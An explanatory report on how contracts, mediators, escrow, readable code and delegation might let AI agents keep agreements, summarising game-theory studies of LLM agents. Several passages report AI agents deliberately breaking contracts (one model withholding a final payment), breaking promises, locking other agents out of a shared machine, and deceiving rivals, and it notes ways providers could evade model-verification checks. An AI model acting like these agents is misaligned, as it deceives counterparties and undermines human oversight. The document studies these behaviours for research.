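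This method shows which facts affect a choice, but not how the model weighed them. It also works only for facts the experimenter can change. A scripted opponent can stop B from expecting a broken promise, but no change to the game can remove a habit B picked up in training. If B fights in every version, the experiment can rule out private information and the commitment problem as causes, but finding the real one would require studying the model itself.

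## Contracts and mediators as enforcement for AI agents

If such an experiment showed that B fights because it expects A to renege, the obvious remedy would be to make the agreement enforceable. A contract can include a fine for whoever breaks it, or a mediator can act for both sides. In theory, either can make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own payoffs.

### How a fine or a mediator changes the game

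The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest example. In this version, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 1, when both could have had 2.

Now suppose a court enforces a contract under which a side that defects pays 2 to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

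| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

With the fine, cooperating earns each side 2 and defecting earns it 1, so both cooperate. Any fine above 1 would work, because a side gains at most 1 by defecting when there is no fine. If both sides expect the fine to be enforced, neither defects, so neither has to pay it.

A fine would also prevent the war in the two-stage game. A gets 7 of the 10 if it keeps its promise and 9 if it reneges in the second stage. If the fine for reneging is more than 2, A keeps its promise and B has no reason to fight.

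A mediator can achieve the same result without transferring any money. Each side can choose its own action or delegate the choice to the mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that side's behalf.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
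| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Whatever B does, A does at least as well by delegating as by defecting.

In the two-stage game, a mediator could divide the prize 7–3 if both sides delegate to it, and fight at once on B's behalf if only B delegates. A would get 7 by delegating and 3 by refusing. This works only if A cannot take back control from the mediator once A has grown stronger.

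In theory, contracts and mediators allow agents to cooperate, but they don't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If agent A expects agent B to reject every contract, or to defect instead of delegating to the mediator, A gains nothing by signing or delegating.

In *Get It Cooperating* (2024), an early test with GPT-4 agents, Yan, Jiang and colleagues let the agents choose the fine for breaking a contract. In one example, an agent would have earned $15 by breaking the contract ($30 minus a $15 fine) and $20 by keeping it. The agents quickly learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game about harvesting apples, they did worse when they could choose more of the contract's terms.

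### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared contracts and mediators with two mechanisms that need no outside enforcer. One is repetition, in which the same players meet again and can punish a defector. The other is reputation, in which players change partners but can see how a new partner has behaved in the past.

They proved that all four mechanisms can work in theory. If a game has an equilibrium such as mutual defection, and every player prefers some other outcome, each mechanism can sustain the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs a full record that also covers earlier partners.

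In each case, the proof has everyone follow the better plan and return to the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from it. The experiment's rules gave each round of repeated play a 0.8 chance of leading to another, for an average of five rounds. In practice, the researchers ran 15 rounds every time and gave later rounds less weight to match those odds. Two players who always cooperate can expect 2 per round, or 10 each over five rounds. A player who defects at once gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With an average of four later rounds, the expected total is 7.

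The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The models played four social dilemmas, in which each player gains by behaving selfishly but everyone would do better if all cooperated, and a fifth game without that conflict. They were told to maximise their own points and made more than 50,000 decisions in total. When contracts or mediators were available, each agent proposed one, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

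The table shows average scores for the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. For example, contracts raised the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.10 to 1.84, or from 0.10 to 0.84 on this scale.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' histories | 0.227 | not tested |
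| Reputation, own history only | 0.321 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but still picked at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Most models could design a working contract, and because the agents voted on the proposals, a group needed only one good proposal.

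The last column comes from a simulation of what might happen if users switched to the models that earned more. Every model started with an equal share of the population, and the more successful models gained share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost share because it sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that failed to cooperate lost share, and nearly all of the remaining population cooperated.

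This result is encouraging because it suggests competition need not destroy cooperation. But the simulation only changed how common each model was, using results from games already played. No model learned anything new, so the simulation can't show what would happen if a developer trained an agent to find loopholes in contracts.

The ranking of the mechanisms is also less general than it looks because, as Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the study compared specific implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Contracts and mediators may have done well because of the voting procedure, and reputation may have done badly because the agents had no shared rule for interpreting one another's histories. Tewolde also warns that such mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders.

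The mechanisms ranked very differently in the fifth game, Stag Hunt. Each player does best by cooperating if the other does too, so neither is tempted to break a promise, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Enforcement is less useful in this situation because the players only need to know what to expect from each other. When everyone cooperates, each player gets 5. The average was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and at least 4.89 with either kind of reputation. Contracts helped least, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to cooperate.

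### Contracts in code and contracts in words

Wyse and colleagues tested contracts in a richer setting, a board game in which two players cross a grid of red and blue squares. A player must hand in a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters. One player has red chips and the other blue, so they often need each other's help. Each can promise to provide the chips for some of the other's later moves and then refuse. Without contracts, players failed to keep about 32 per cent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

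The players could also negotiate a binding contract before the game. In the formal version, the contract was a list of squares that a program read to transfer each chip automatically. A player that lacked a chip it owed scored zero. In the natural-language version, another model reread the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a formal contract and 46 per cent with a natural-language one. The natural-language contracts were also binding and covered about as many squares as the formal ones. Errors by the judging model do not explain the lower rate, since it wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves.

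The difference came from how often the agents tried to arrange more help during the game. Each player needed two chips from the other, but a typical contract provided only about 1.3, so they had to arrange the rest themselves. Agents with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 such arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 for agents with formal contracts. Agents with natural-language contracts were also more likely to cite the contract as a reason when they declined to trade (94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent). They seem to have assumed that a vague agreement covered more than it did.

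The study used six models, none of them among the strongest now available. Most played each board only once under each type of contract. Stronger models might write clearer agreements or notice what was missing.

On some boards, one player was stronger because it could finish alone. Formal contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In Nanjing, too, the ability to commit mostly benefited the declining side. A contract needs both sides to sign, and a stronger side that expects to gain nothing has no reason to do so.

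A few boards create something close to a shift in power. If both squares next to the goal are blue, the player with blue chips may stop needing its partner partway through, while the partner still needs a blue chip to finish. Without a contract, players in this position broke their promises about 30 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 21 per cent with a contract that gave players a share of the points their partner earned for finishing, which made helping more attractive but did not force them to help.

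### Contracts that nobody enforces

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied contracts with no enforcer. AI agents acting as a customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. In most versions, ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and some supplies never arrived. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

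The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one agent worse off, on average, than it would have been without a deal. The problem was greatest where supplies were least predictable. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

The agents' contracts lacked useful clauses, such as one letting the supplier make up a shortfall the following week or one letting the customer deduct it from the next payment. The agents included such clauses only when the instructions encouraged them to, and even then the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

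Stricter enforcement could make these omissions more expensive. Even if both sides tried to comply, the average contract had about a 10 per cent chance of failing. A court that fined every failure would sometimes punish a supplier whose tomatoes had spoiled by chance. To avoid this, it would need to distinguish accidental spoilage from a deliberate breach, but only the supplier could see the spoilage in this game.

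A test of whether the agents would keep a contract paired each one with a program that complied until the agent broke the terms. The agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, had the highest rate. It typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. Its average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a customer that complied.

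Making contracts easier to keep did not reduce these breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed about 94 per cent of customers' breaches and about 56 per cent of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. The agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and a customer that will never deal with the supplier again gains by withholding the last payment. This is the result that the theory of commitment problems predicts, rather than evidence of poor bargaining.

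Breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, when the researchers told agents not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again. But a supplier cannot rely on such instructions unless it knows that the customer has them.

### Mechanisms described only in the instructions

There is even less reason to assume an enforcer exists in the most dangerous settings. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about risks such as military escalation and election manipulation, each based on a simple two-player game. In one, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Across 15 models, each playing against itself, the players reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 per cent of the time.

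The researchers then tested five mechanisms on six of the models by describing the mechanisms in the instructions. A mediator raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62 per cent to about 93. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. *CoopEval* found nearly the reverse, but the two studies used the same terms for different mechanisms.

The mediator in *GT-HARMBENCH* only recommended an action to each player and could not act for anyone. A recommendation can be enough when players merely need to coordinate, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player still gains by ignoring it and defecting. Prisoner's Dilemmas made up 490 of the 1,535 scenarios, so a success rate of 93 per cent means that the models must have cooperated in at least about three-quarters of those dilemmas, following advice that went against their own interests. This is encouraging if future agents are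 equally compliant, but nothing enforced the advice, and an agent trained to maximise its payoff might ignore it.

Mentioning a contract raised the rate of crashes from 6 to 38 per cent in Chicken, a game based on two drivers who speed towards each other. Each driver would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The models often went straight because the mention of a contract led them to expect the other driver to swerve. They could do so because the contract in this experiment wasn't binding. A contract that bound both drivers to swerve would have prevented either from going straight.

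### An enforcer that one side can outgrow

In *CoopEval* and the board game, by contrast, a program carried out the formal contracts. It never failed and was free to use, and no player could threaten it or switch it off. The balance of power also stayed much the same, except on the few boards where one player stopped needing its partner. These experiments show that many agents can use good enforcement when they have it, but not where two rivals would get it.

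Two companies whose agents negotiate a supply contract can usually rely on a court that is stronger than either of them, but states have no such court. Adding a perfect enforcer to a game between two states therefore removes the commitment problem by assumption.

The difficulty is greater still if a side's growing strength also helps it resist the enforcer. Write F for the penalty for breaking a promise, s for the probability that the enforcer can make A pay it, and g for what A would gain by reneging. A will keep its promise if

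s × F > g.

In the two-stage game, g is 2. A would renege in the second stage, after it has become stronger, so the contract deters A only if the expected penalty at that point is more than 2. Suppose the penalty is 5 and the enforcer's chance of collecting it falls from 0.8 today to 0.3 by the second stage. The expected penalty falls from 4 to 1.5, so A will renege. B can foresee this, and it fights in the first stage just as it would without a contract.

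A larger fine helps only if the enforcer can still make A pay it. A mediator has the same weakness, because a sufficiently powerful A can override what the mediator does on A's behalf.

AI agents could face this problem on a small scale. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents on a shared machine, one agent often locked the others out. A program on that machine enforcing a contract between them would have been reliable only until one agent gained control of the machine. Running the program somewhere none of the agents could reach would solve this. But if a government or company had an AI that gave it a decisive advantage over everyone else, there might be nowhere it couldn't reach.

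### When weaker enforcement is enough

Imperfect enforcement can still work if the expected penalty exceeds what A would gain by reneging, and A gains little when the shift in power is small. Suppose A's chance of winning in the second stage of Quek's game rises from 50 to 55 per cent, instead of to 70. Reneging would then increase A's share from 7 to only 7.5. An enforcer with a 30 per cent chance of collecting a fine of 2 would impose an expected penalty of 0.6, which is enough to deter A from reneging for a gain of 0.5, but not for the gain of 2 in the original game.

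Enforcement can also help when advance payments are slightly too small to prevent war. In the two-year example based on Powell's theory, fighting this year is worth 16 to B, but the best deal A can offer is worth only 15, because A will be able to get 5 by fighting next year. If an enforcer could reduce the value to A of fighting next year from 5 to 4, B could keep 6 of next year's prize, provided B makes the offer. With all 10 of this year's prize, B would get 16 from the deal, the same as from war.

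If the shift were as large as possible, B would be certain to win this year and A next year. Fighting now would be worth 18 to B, and a deal would be worth at most 12. The enforcer would have to add 6 to A's cost of fighting, which is three times what the war costs A.

Escrow leaves the enforcer less to do later. A deposits something valuable with a third party before power shifts, and forfeits it if A reneges. The third party then only has to keep what it already holds, rather than take something from a stronger A. The deposit doesn't need to be valuable to B. An asset worth 3 to A and nothing to B couldn't buy B off, but the threat of losing it would stop A from reneging to gain 2. However, A must have something suitable to deposit, and the third party must be able to keep it out of A's reach.

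Staged transfers reduce the deposit needed. Suppose a customer buys ten deliveries at $10 each. If the customer pays for everything at the end, it can gain $100 by refusing to pay, so the supplier needs a $100 deposit. If it pays after each delivery and the supplier stops as soon as a payment is missed, the customer never owes more than $10, so a $10 deposit is enough to remove any gain from withholding a payment.

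Without a deposit, a buyer in a staged deal can still withhold the last payment, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Holding that payment in escrow would prevent this, provided that someone could confirm that the food had arrived. The supplier would need to give a deposit as well, since suppliers also broke contracts when their costs rose.

None of the four recent studies varied how far or how fast power shifted, so these remedies have not been tested directly on this problem. In theory, they should work best when power shifts gradually, because a deposit that covers one small shift could be renewed for the next. If a new weapon or AI system changes the balance all at once, the enforcer has to be strong enough to hold A to its entire promise.

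## Commitment through code that the other side can inspect

Two sides may be able to bind themselves to an agreement even when no outsider is strong enough to enforce it. A program's code determines what it will do, so revealing the code can offer proof of future behavior that a person can't give. If two programs can read each other's code before they act, each can make its choice depend on what it reads.

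### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Suppose A and B both submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used earlier, the two identical programs cooperate and each side gets 2. If A submits any other program, B's program defects, so A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, and can't get the 3 for defecting while B cooperates. The same is true for B. Neither side can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

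The same idea could prevent the war in the two-stage game. A submits a program that demands 7 in both stages, and B submits one that accepts if it finds exactly that program and otherwise fights at once. A gets 7 instead of 3, without a court to collect a fine or a mediator to act for either side. But this works only if A's program stays in control during the second stage, when A could gain 2 by replacing it.

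Checking for identical code is also fragile, because one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a more tolerant program, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. Earlier work showed that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's.

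Another solution is for a program to simulate its opponent. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Suppose that probability is 5 per cent. When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. After 20 steps on average, one of the simulated copies cooperates unconditionally. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back to the original program. A program that always defects against this opponent gets 3 with 5 per cent probability and 1 otherwise. It averages 1.1, which is less than a program that cooperates would get.

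### Language models as readers of code

Ordinary programs have been poor at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received their opponents' code, the top three did not use it and played at random. An LLM might do better, because it can estimate what a program is likely to do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes LLMs used this way as "approximate interpreters".

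Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave LLMs 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

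This is accurate enough for some deals, since B only needs to be 50 per cent sure that A will keep a promise of 5 in the two-stage game. But the people who wrote these programs were not trying to fool a reader, and a program that cooperates with a constant cooperator may still exploit other opponents.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents had instructions to cooperate, some to deceive when it benefited them, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the score-maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game.

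These results don't show that readable code produced the cooperation. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it could reward or punish its opponent without reading any code. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards.

Glass replaced code with plain language. Each of nine strategies was a short text, and an LLM read two at a time to decide whether the first would share a sum of money with the second or take it all. The most successful strategy shared only with those that would share with it. The one that always took everything came last, because only the strategy that always shared gave it anything. But sharing required little sacrifice under Glass's scoring, since receiving a share was worth about five times what a player lost by giving one. The LLM also applied every text as written, so no player could show one strategy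 and follow another.

### Revealing a secret only to a program that will not exploit it

Real rivals have secrets, unlike the players in Tennenholtz's model. B may be able to prove its strength but refuse because the proof would also reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country whose army has a weak point. Inspectors assessing the army's strength would also learn where the weak point was, and their government could then attack there.

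In the earlier war example, if B has a low cost of war, it can get 35 by fighting, or 42.5 if it proves its cost by letting A inspect it and the two sides share the savings from peace equally. But suppose the inspection would also let A make a surprise attack that costs B 20. B would then get 22.5, so it would rather keep its cost secret and fight for 35.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side can make its disclosure depend on the other side's program. B's program reveals the secret only if A's program will accept the 57.5–42.5 split and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, B's program reveals nothing and fights. A gets 57.5 by submitting a program that meets these conditions and 50 from war, so it has no reason to submit any other.

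DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a general result of this kind. If an outcome is possible in the game and gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others did their best to punish it, then some set of programs reaches that outcome in equilibrium, even if the players start with private information. This includes outcomes with no waste, which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be unreachable in many bargaining problems. The two results are consistent because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to sides that can lie about what they know, while DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that anything a program discloses is true.

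The proof also assumes that each program can read the others and binds the player who submits it. The players must start with the same beliefs about each other's secrets and have a common source of random numbers, in case the agreement involves a lottery. They must also aim for the same outcome, because many peaceful agreements can be equilibria and the theorem provides no way to choose among them.

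The simplest version again requires the programs to match exactly. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulation method so that different programs can cooperate if they behave acceptably. Cheats can exploit the extended method slightly. If the programs cooperate unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's highest payoff.

Reading an agent's code might expose its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they can inspect each other and report only what their programs allow. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for an inventor who needs to describe an idea to an investor without having it stolen. The two sides' agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that is meant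 to keep even the machine's owner out. The system releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that this is safe only for ideas below a certain value, because a more valuable idea gives the hardware's operators more reason to break in.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

The main objection to all these schemes is that B has to know A will really run the program it showed. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem and say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough to meet their paper's assumptions.

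LLM agents make the problem harder. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. It also depends on the instructions in its prompt, the tools it can use, and an operator who can change any of these. In the catering experiment described earlier, one added instruction greatly reduced how often agents broke their contracts. A rival that had checked only the weights would have missed that instruction.

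Most models run on a provider's computers, where outsiders cannot see them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a customer could easily miss, including a smaller model, a different hidden prompt or less reasoning before each answer. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that found researchers had used 17 unofficial services in 187 papers. The services claimed to be compatible with well-known models.

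There are several ways to check which model is running, but each has a serious gap:

- Secure hardware can certify which model it has loaded. This requires trusting the chip's maker, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware.
- A checker can rerun the model and compare its internal activity with a record from the provider. The checker needs the weights, which the owner of a closed model won't share. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked and compute a matching record afterwards.
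- A customer can compare a service's answers statistically with those of a trusted copy. This needs no help from the provider, but it does need the trusted copy. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), one such test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across a range of altered models.
- The provider can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right model, without revealing the weights or the prompt.

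Song's system produces proofs of this last kind. One proof for a very small model took seven and a half minutes to compute, though anyone can check such a proof in a fraction of a second. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every response and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer checking that they got the model they paid for, but in a negotiation the replaced words could include the one that accepts or rejects the deal. Stricter settings need much more computing, and the proof does not show whether the information from an agent's tools is true.

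Agents also have trouble using this kind of evidence. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to describe an invention to a possible buyer and scored how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the instructions described the environment as insecure and 0.45 when they described it as secure. Adding a successful hardware check raised the average only to 0.47, and it made three models, including GPT-4o, reveal less. A failed check cut the average to 0.09. An LLM receives the result of such a check only as text in its input, and in this experiment the text was false because none of the agents was running on secure hardware.

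Even a perfect proof of what an agent has already done doesn't guarantee what it will do later, which is the concern in a commitment problem. In the two-stage game, A could prove in the first stage that it was running the honest program, then replace it once power had shifted. To prevent this, the program would have to run somewhere A could not alter it, and it would also have to control whatever A would otherwise use to renege.

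Like a court, such a system fails if A becomes strong enough to overcome it. Its advantage over a court is that nobody has to decide afterwards who broke the agreement. It is therefore most promising for deals that the program can carry out entirely by itself, such as a swap of digital assets, and least promising when A keeps an army that the program does not control.

### Similarity instead of inspection

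Agents that can't read each other's code might still know that they tend to make the same choices. Suppose two agents both plan to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and A considers defecting. If B would make the same switch with probability b, A can expect

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b.

If b is more than one-half, this is less than the 2 A gets by cooperating. The reasoning is controversial because A's choice may be evidence of what B will do but does not cause it, so many decision theorists say A should defect anyway.

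*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs reason this way by telling nine models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of them never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity and always did at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, and never cooperated at 100 per cent.

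Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests, which ranged from moral dilemmas to coin tosses. The type of test made little difference to most of the models, which responded even to scores based on coin tosses or dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

Models also overestimated how similar they were to others. When the researchers measured similarity by comparing answers to a very hard exam, the scores were low and the models almost always defected, earning 1.02 on average. When the models judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations, they earned 1.62. Full cooperation would have earned 2. They did better only because their partners made the same mistake, and an agent that imitated their style and then defected could have exploited them.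 Tewolde describes this kind of cooperation as "poorly grounded". A similarity score is much weaker evidence than a program that B can read, and it doesn't bind either agent to cooperate.

### When commitment itself causes the fight

Even if all these problems were solved, and any agent could bind itself and prove it, two agents might bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met.

In the earlier example of incompatible demands, A can ask for 70 or 55 of the 100 and B for 45 or 30, while war gives A 50 and B 25. If A binds itself to 70 and B sees this before committing, B's best reply is 30, and if B binds itself to 45 first, A's best reply is 55. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit before seeing the other's commitment, their demands add up to 115 and they go to war, even if both would now like to back down.

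DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), treats incompatible commitments as a central risk. In the model, two agents first decide which commitments to make, when to make them, and how much to learn about each other's. They then bargain under those commitments. If one has committed to demanding 50 per cent and the other 70, they can't agree, and each does whatever it committed to do in that case, which may be to fight.

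Agent A can commit to a program that makes its demand depend on what agent B would do. The program could demand everything if it can prove that B would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. It could also refuse to look at B's commitments. Committing early helps B only if A learns of the commitment and gives way, so B has less reason to do it if A won't look. But B may also be refusing to look, and then neither can adjust to the other.

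DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is credible and that neither side has private information, so neither of Fearon's causes can explain these fights. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. The model is a framework for thinking about the problem. It does not predict that such clashes will happen or estimate how often they would.

### Agreements that do not depend on who would have won

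Two sides heading for a clash could agree to toss a coin instead, but only if both prefer that to what they expect to happen otherwise. In Chicken, each driver may be confident that the other will swerve, and so have no reason to agree.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The players first commit to what they will do for each pair of announcements, and then announce "dare" or "swerve" instead of doing it. The table shows A's payoff first.

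| Choices | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from letting B concede completely, a move it would never normally make, which gives A 8 and B nothing. If A announces "dare" and B announces "swerve", B concedes and A pays it 3, so A ends up with 5 and B with 3. If both announce "dare", they draw lots between a real crash and both swerving, which gives each −2 on average.

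Making only a crash less harmful would encourage both drivers to dare. This agreement avoids that by halving every payoff and then adding 2.5, so a driver should still dare if the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. If both drivers choose as they would have before, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on who would have won.

The agreement makes a crash less likely and less damaging on average, but crashes can still happen. It also needs enforcement to ensure that B concedes and A pays. In an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied promises that the other side can check by watching what happens. Watching is easier than inspecting code, but noticing a broken promise does not undo it. Several such agreements may also exist, and the two sides can disagree about which to adopt. In randomly generated games, allowing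 payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to choose between them.

A surrogate goal is a related device that one side can adopt alone. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine a rival, Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she is no worse off than if she had bought the advertisements, and Bob's business is unharmed.

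The agent has to treat the two threats alike. If it gives in less often to the harmless one, Alice will go back to threatening advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways to get this behavior from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using 101 scenarios. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it on suitable examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The procedure also had the fewest side effects, such as the model trying to keep money from burning when nobody had made a threat.

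The study did not test whether a rival would switch to the harmless threat. Alice has no reason to switch unless she believes Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, and Bob would gain by pretending that it does. She would need to verify the agent's training, prompts and the procedure around it, which is the same problem she would face with any other program Bob showed her.

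## What this means for negotiations delegated to AI agents

Bob gains by leaving the negotiation to an agent whose priorities differ slightly from his own. This idea predates AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained that people can make a position credible by sending a delegate who is known to hold to it. One of his examples is an extortionist who hires thugs and sadists, because a victim who doubts that the extortionist would carry out a threat will still believe that a thug would. In the 1980s, economists applied this reasoning, called strategic delegation, to companies, whose owners can gain against competitors by hiring managers with different incentives from their own.

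### What fixed instructions are worth

In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100, and war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. If A makes a single final demand, it can take 75 and B will accept. But if B sends an agent with unchangeable orders to fight rather than accept less than 45, and A knows this, A will settle, because it gets 55 by settling and only 50 by fighting. B then gets 45 instead of 25, even though it is no stronger than before.

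The orders have no effect if B can change them. If A demands 70, B would rather have 30 than fight for 25, so B tells its agent to accept. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to take the original orders seriously.

An honest agent's promise has the same weakness as a program that B has inspected, because A can replace either one once power has shifted. B should therefore trust the agent's promise no more than it would trust A's own. The experiments on whether LLMs keep promises tested only the agents, but a rival also needs to know whether the people behind them will honor those promises.

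If changing the agent lowered A's payoff by more than 2, the promise would be credible. Replacing a general or an ambassador is slow and usually public, but a principal can edit an LLM agent's instructions in seconds without anyone outside noticing. An AI agent may therefore be a less credible delegate than a person unless the other side can verify what the agent is running.

### Credibility and human oversight

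An agent that nobody could override would prevent the war in the two-stage game, and A would get 7 instead of 3. But A could not stop the agent if it went wrong. Write e for the chance of a serious error and L for what that error would cost A. Giving up control is worthwhile for A only if

e × L < 4.

With a 1 per cent chance of error, A should give up control only if it would lose less than 400, or 40 times the prize, from an error. A can safely give control to an agent that can spend only a small prepaid balance, but not to one that controls weapons, whose errors would also do much of their harm to other people.

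Developers have good reasons for wanting agents to accept correction. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains that developers shape a model's goals only indirectly, through training. The rewards may not match what the developers wanted, and a goal that looked right in training may lead to bad behaviour in new circumstances. Nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model's goals are good. Letting people stop the model may prevent a disaster if its goals are bad, and usually does little harm if they are good.

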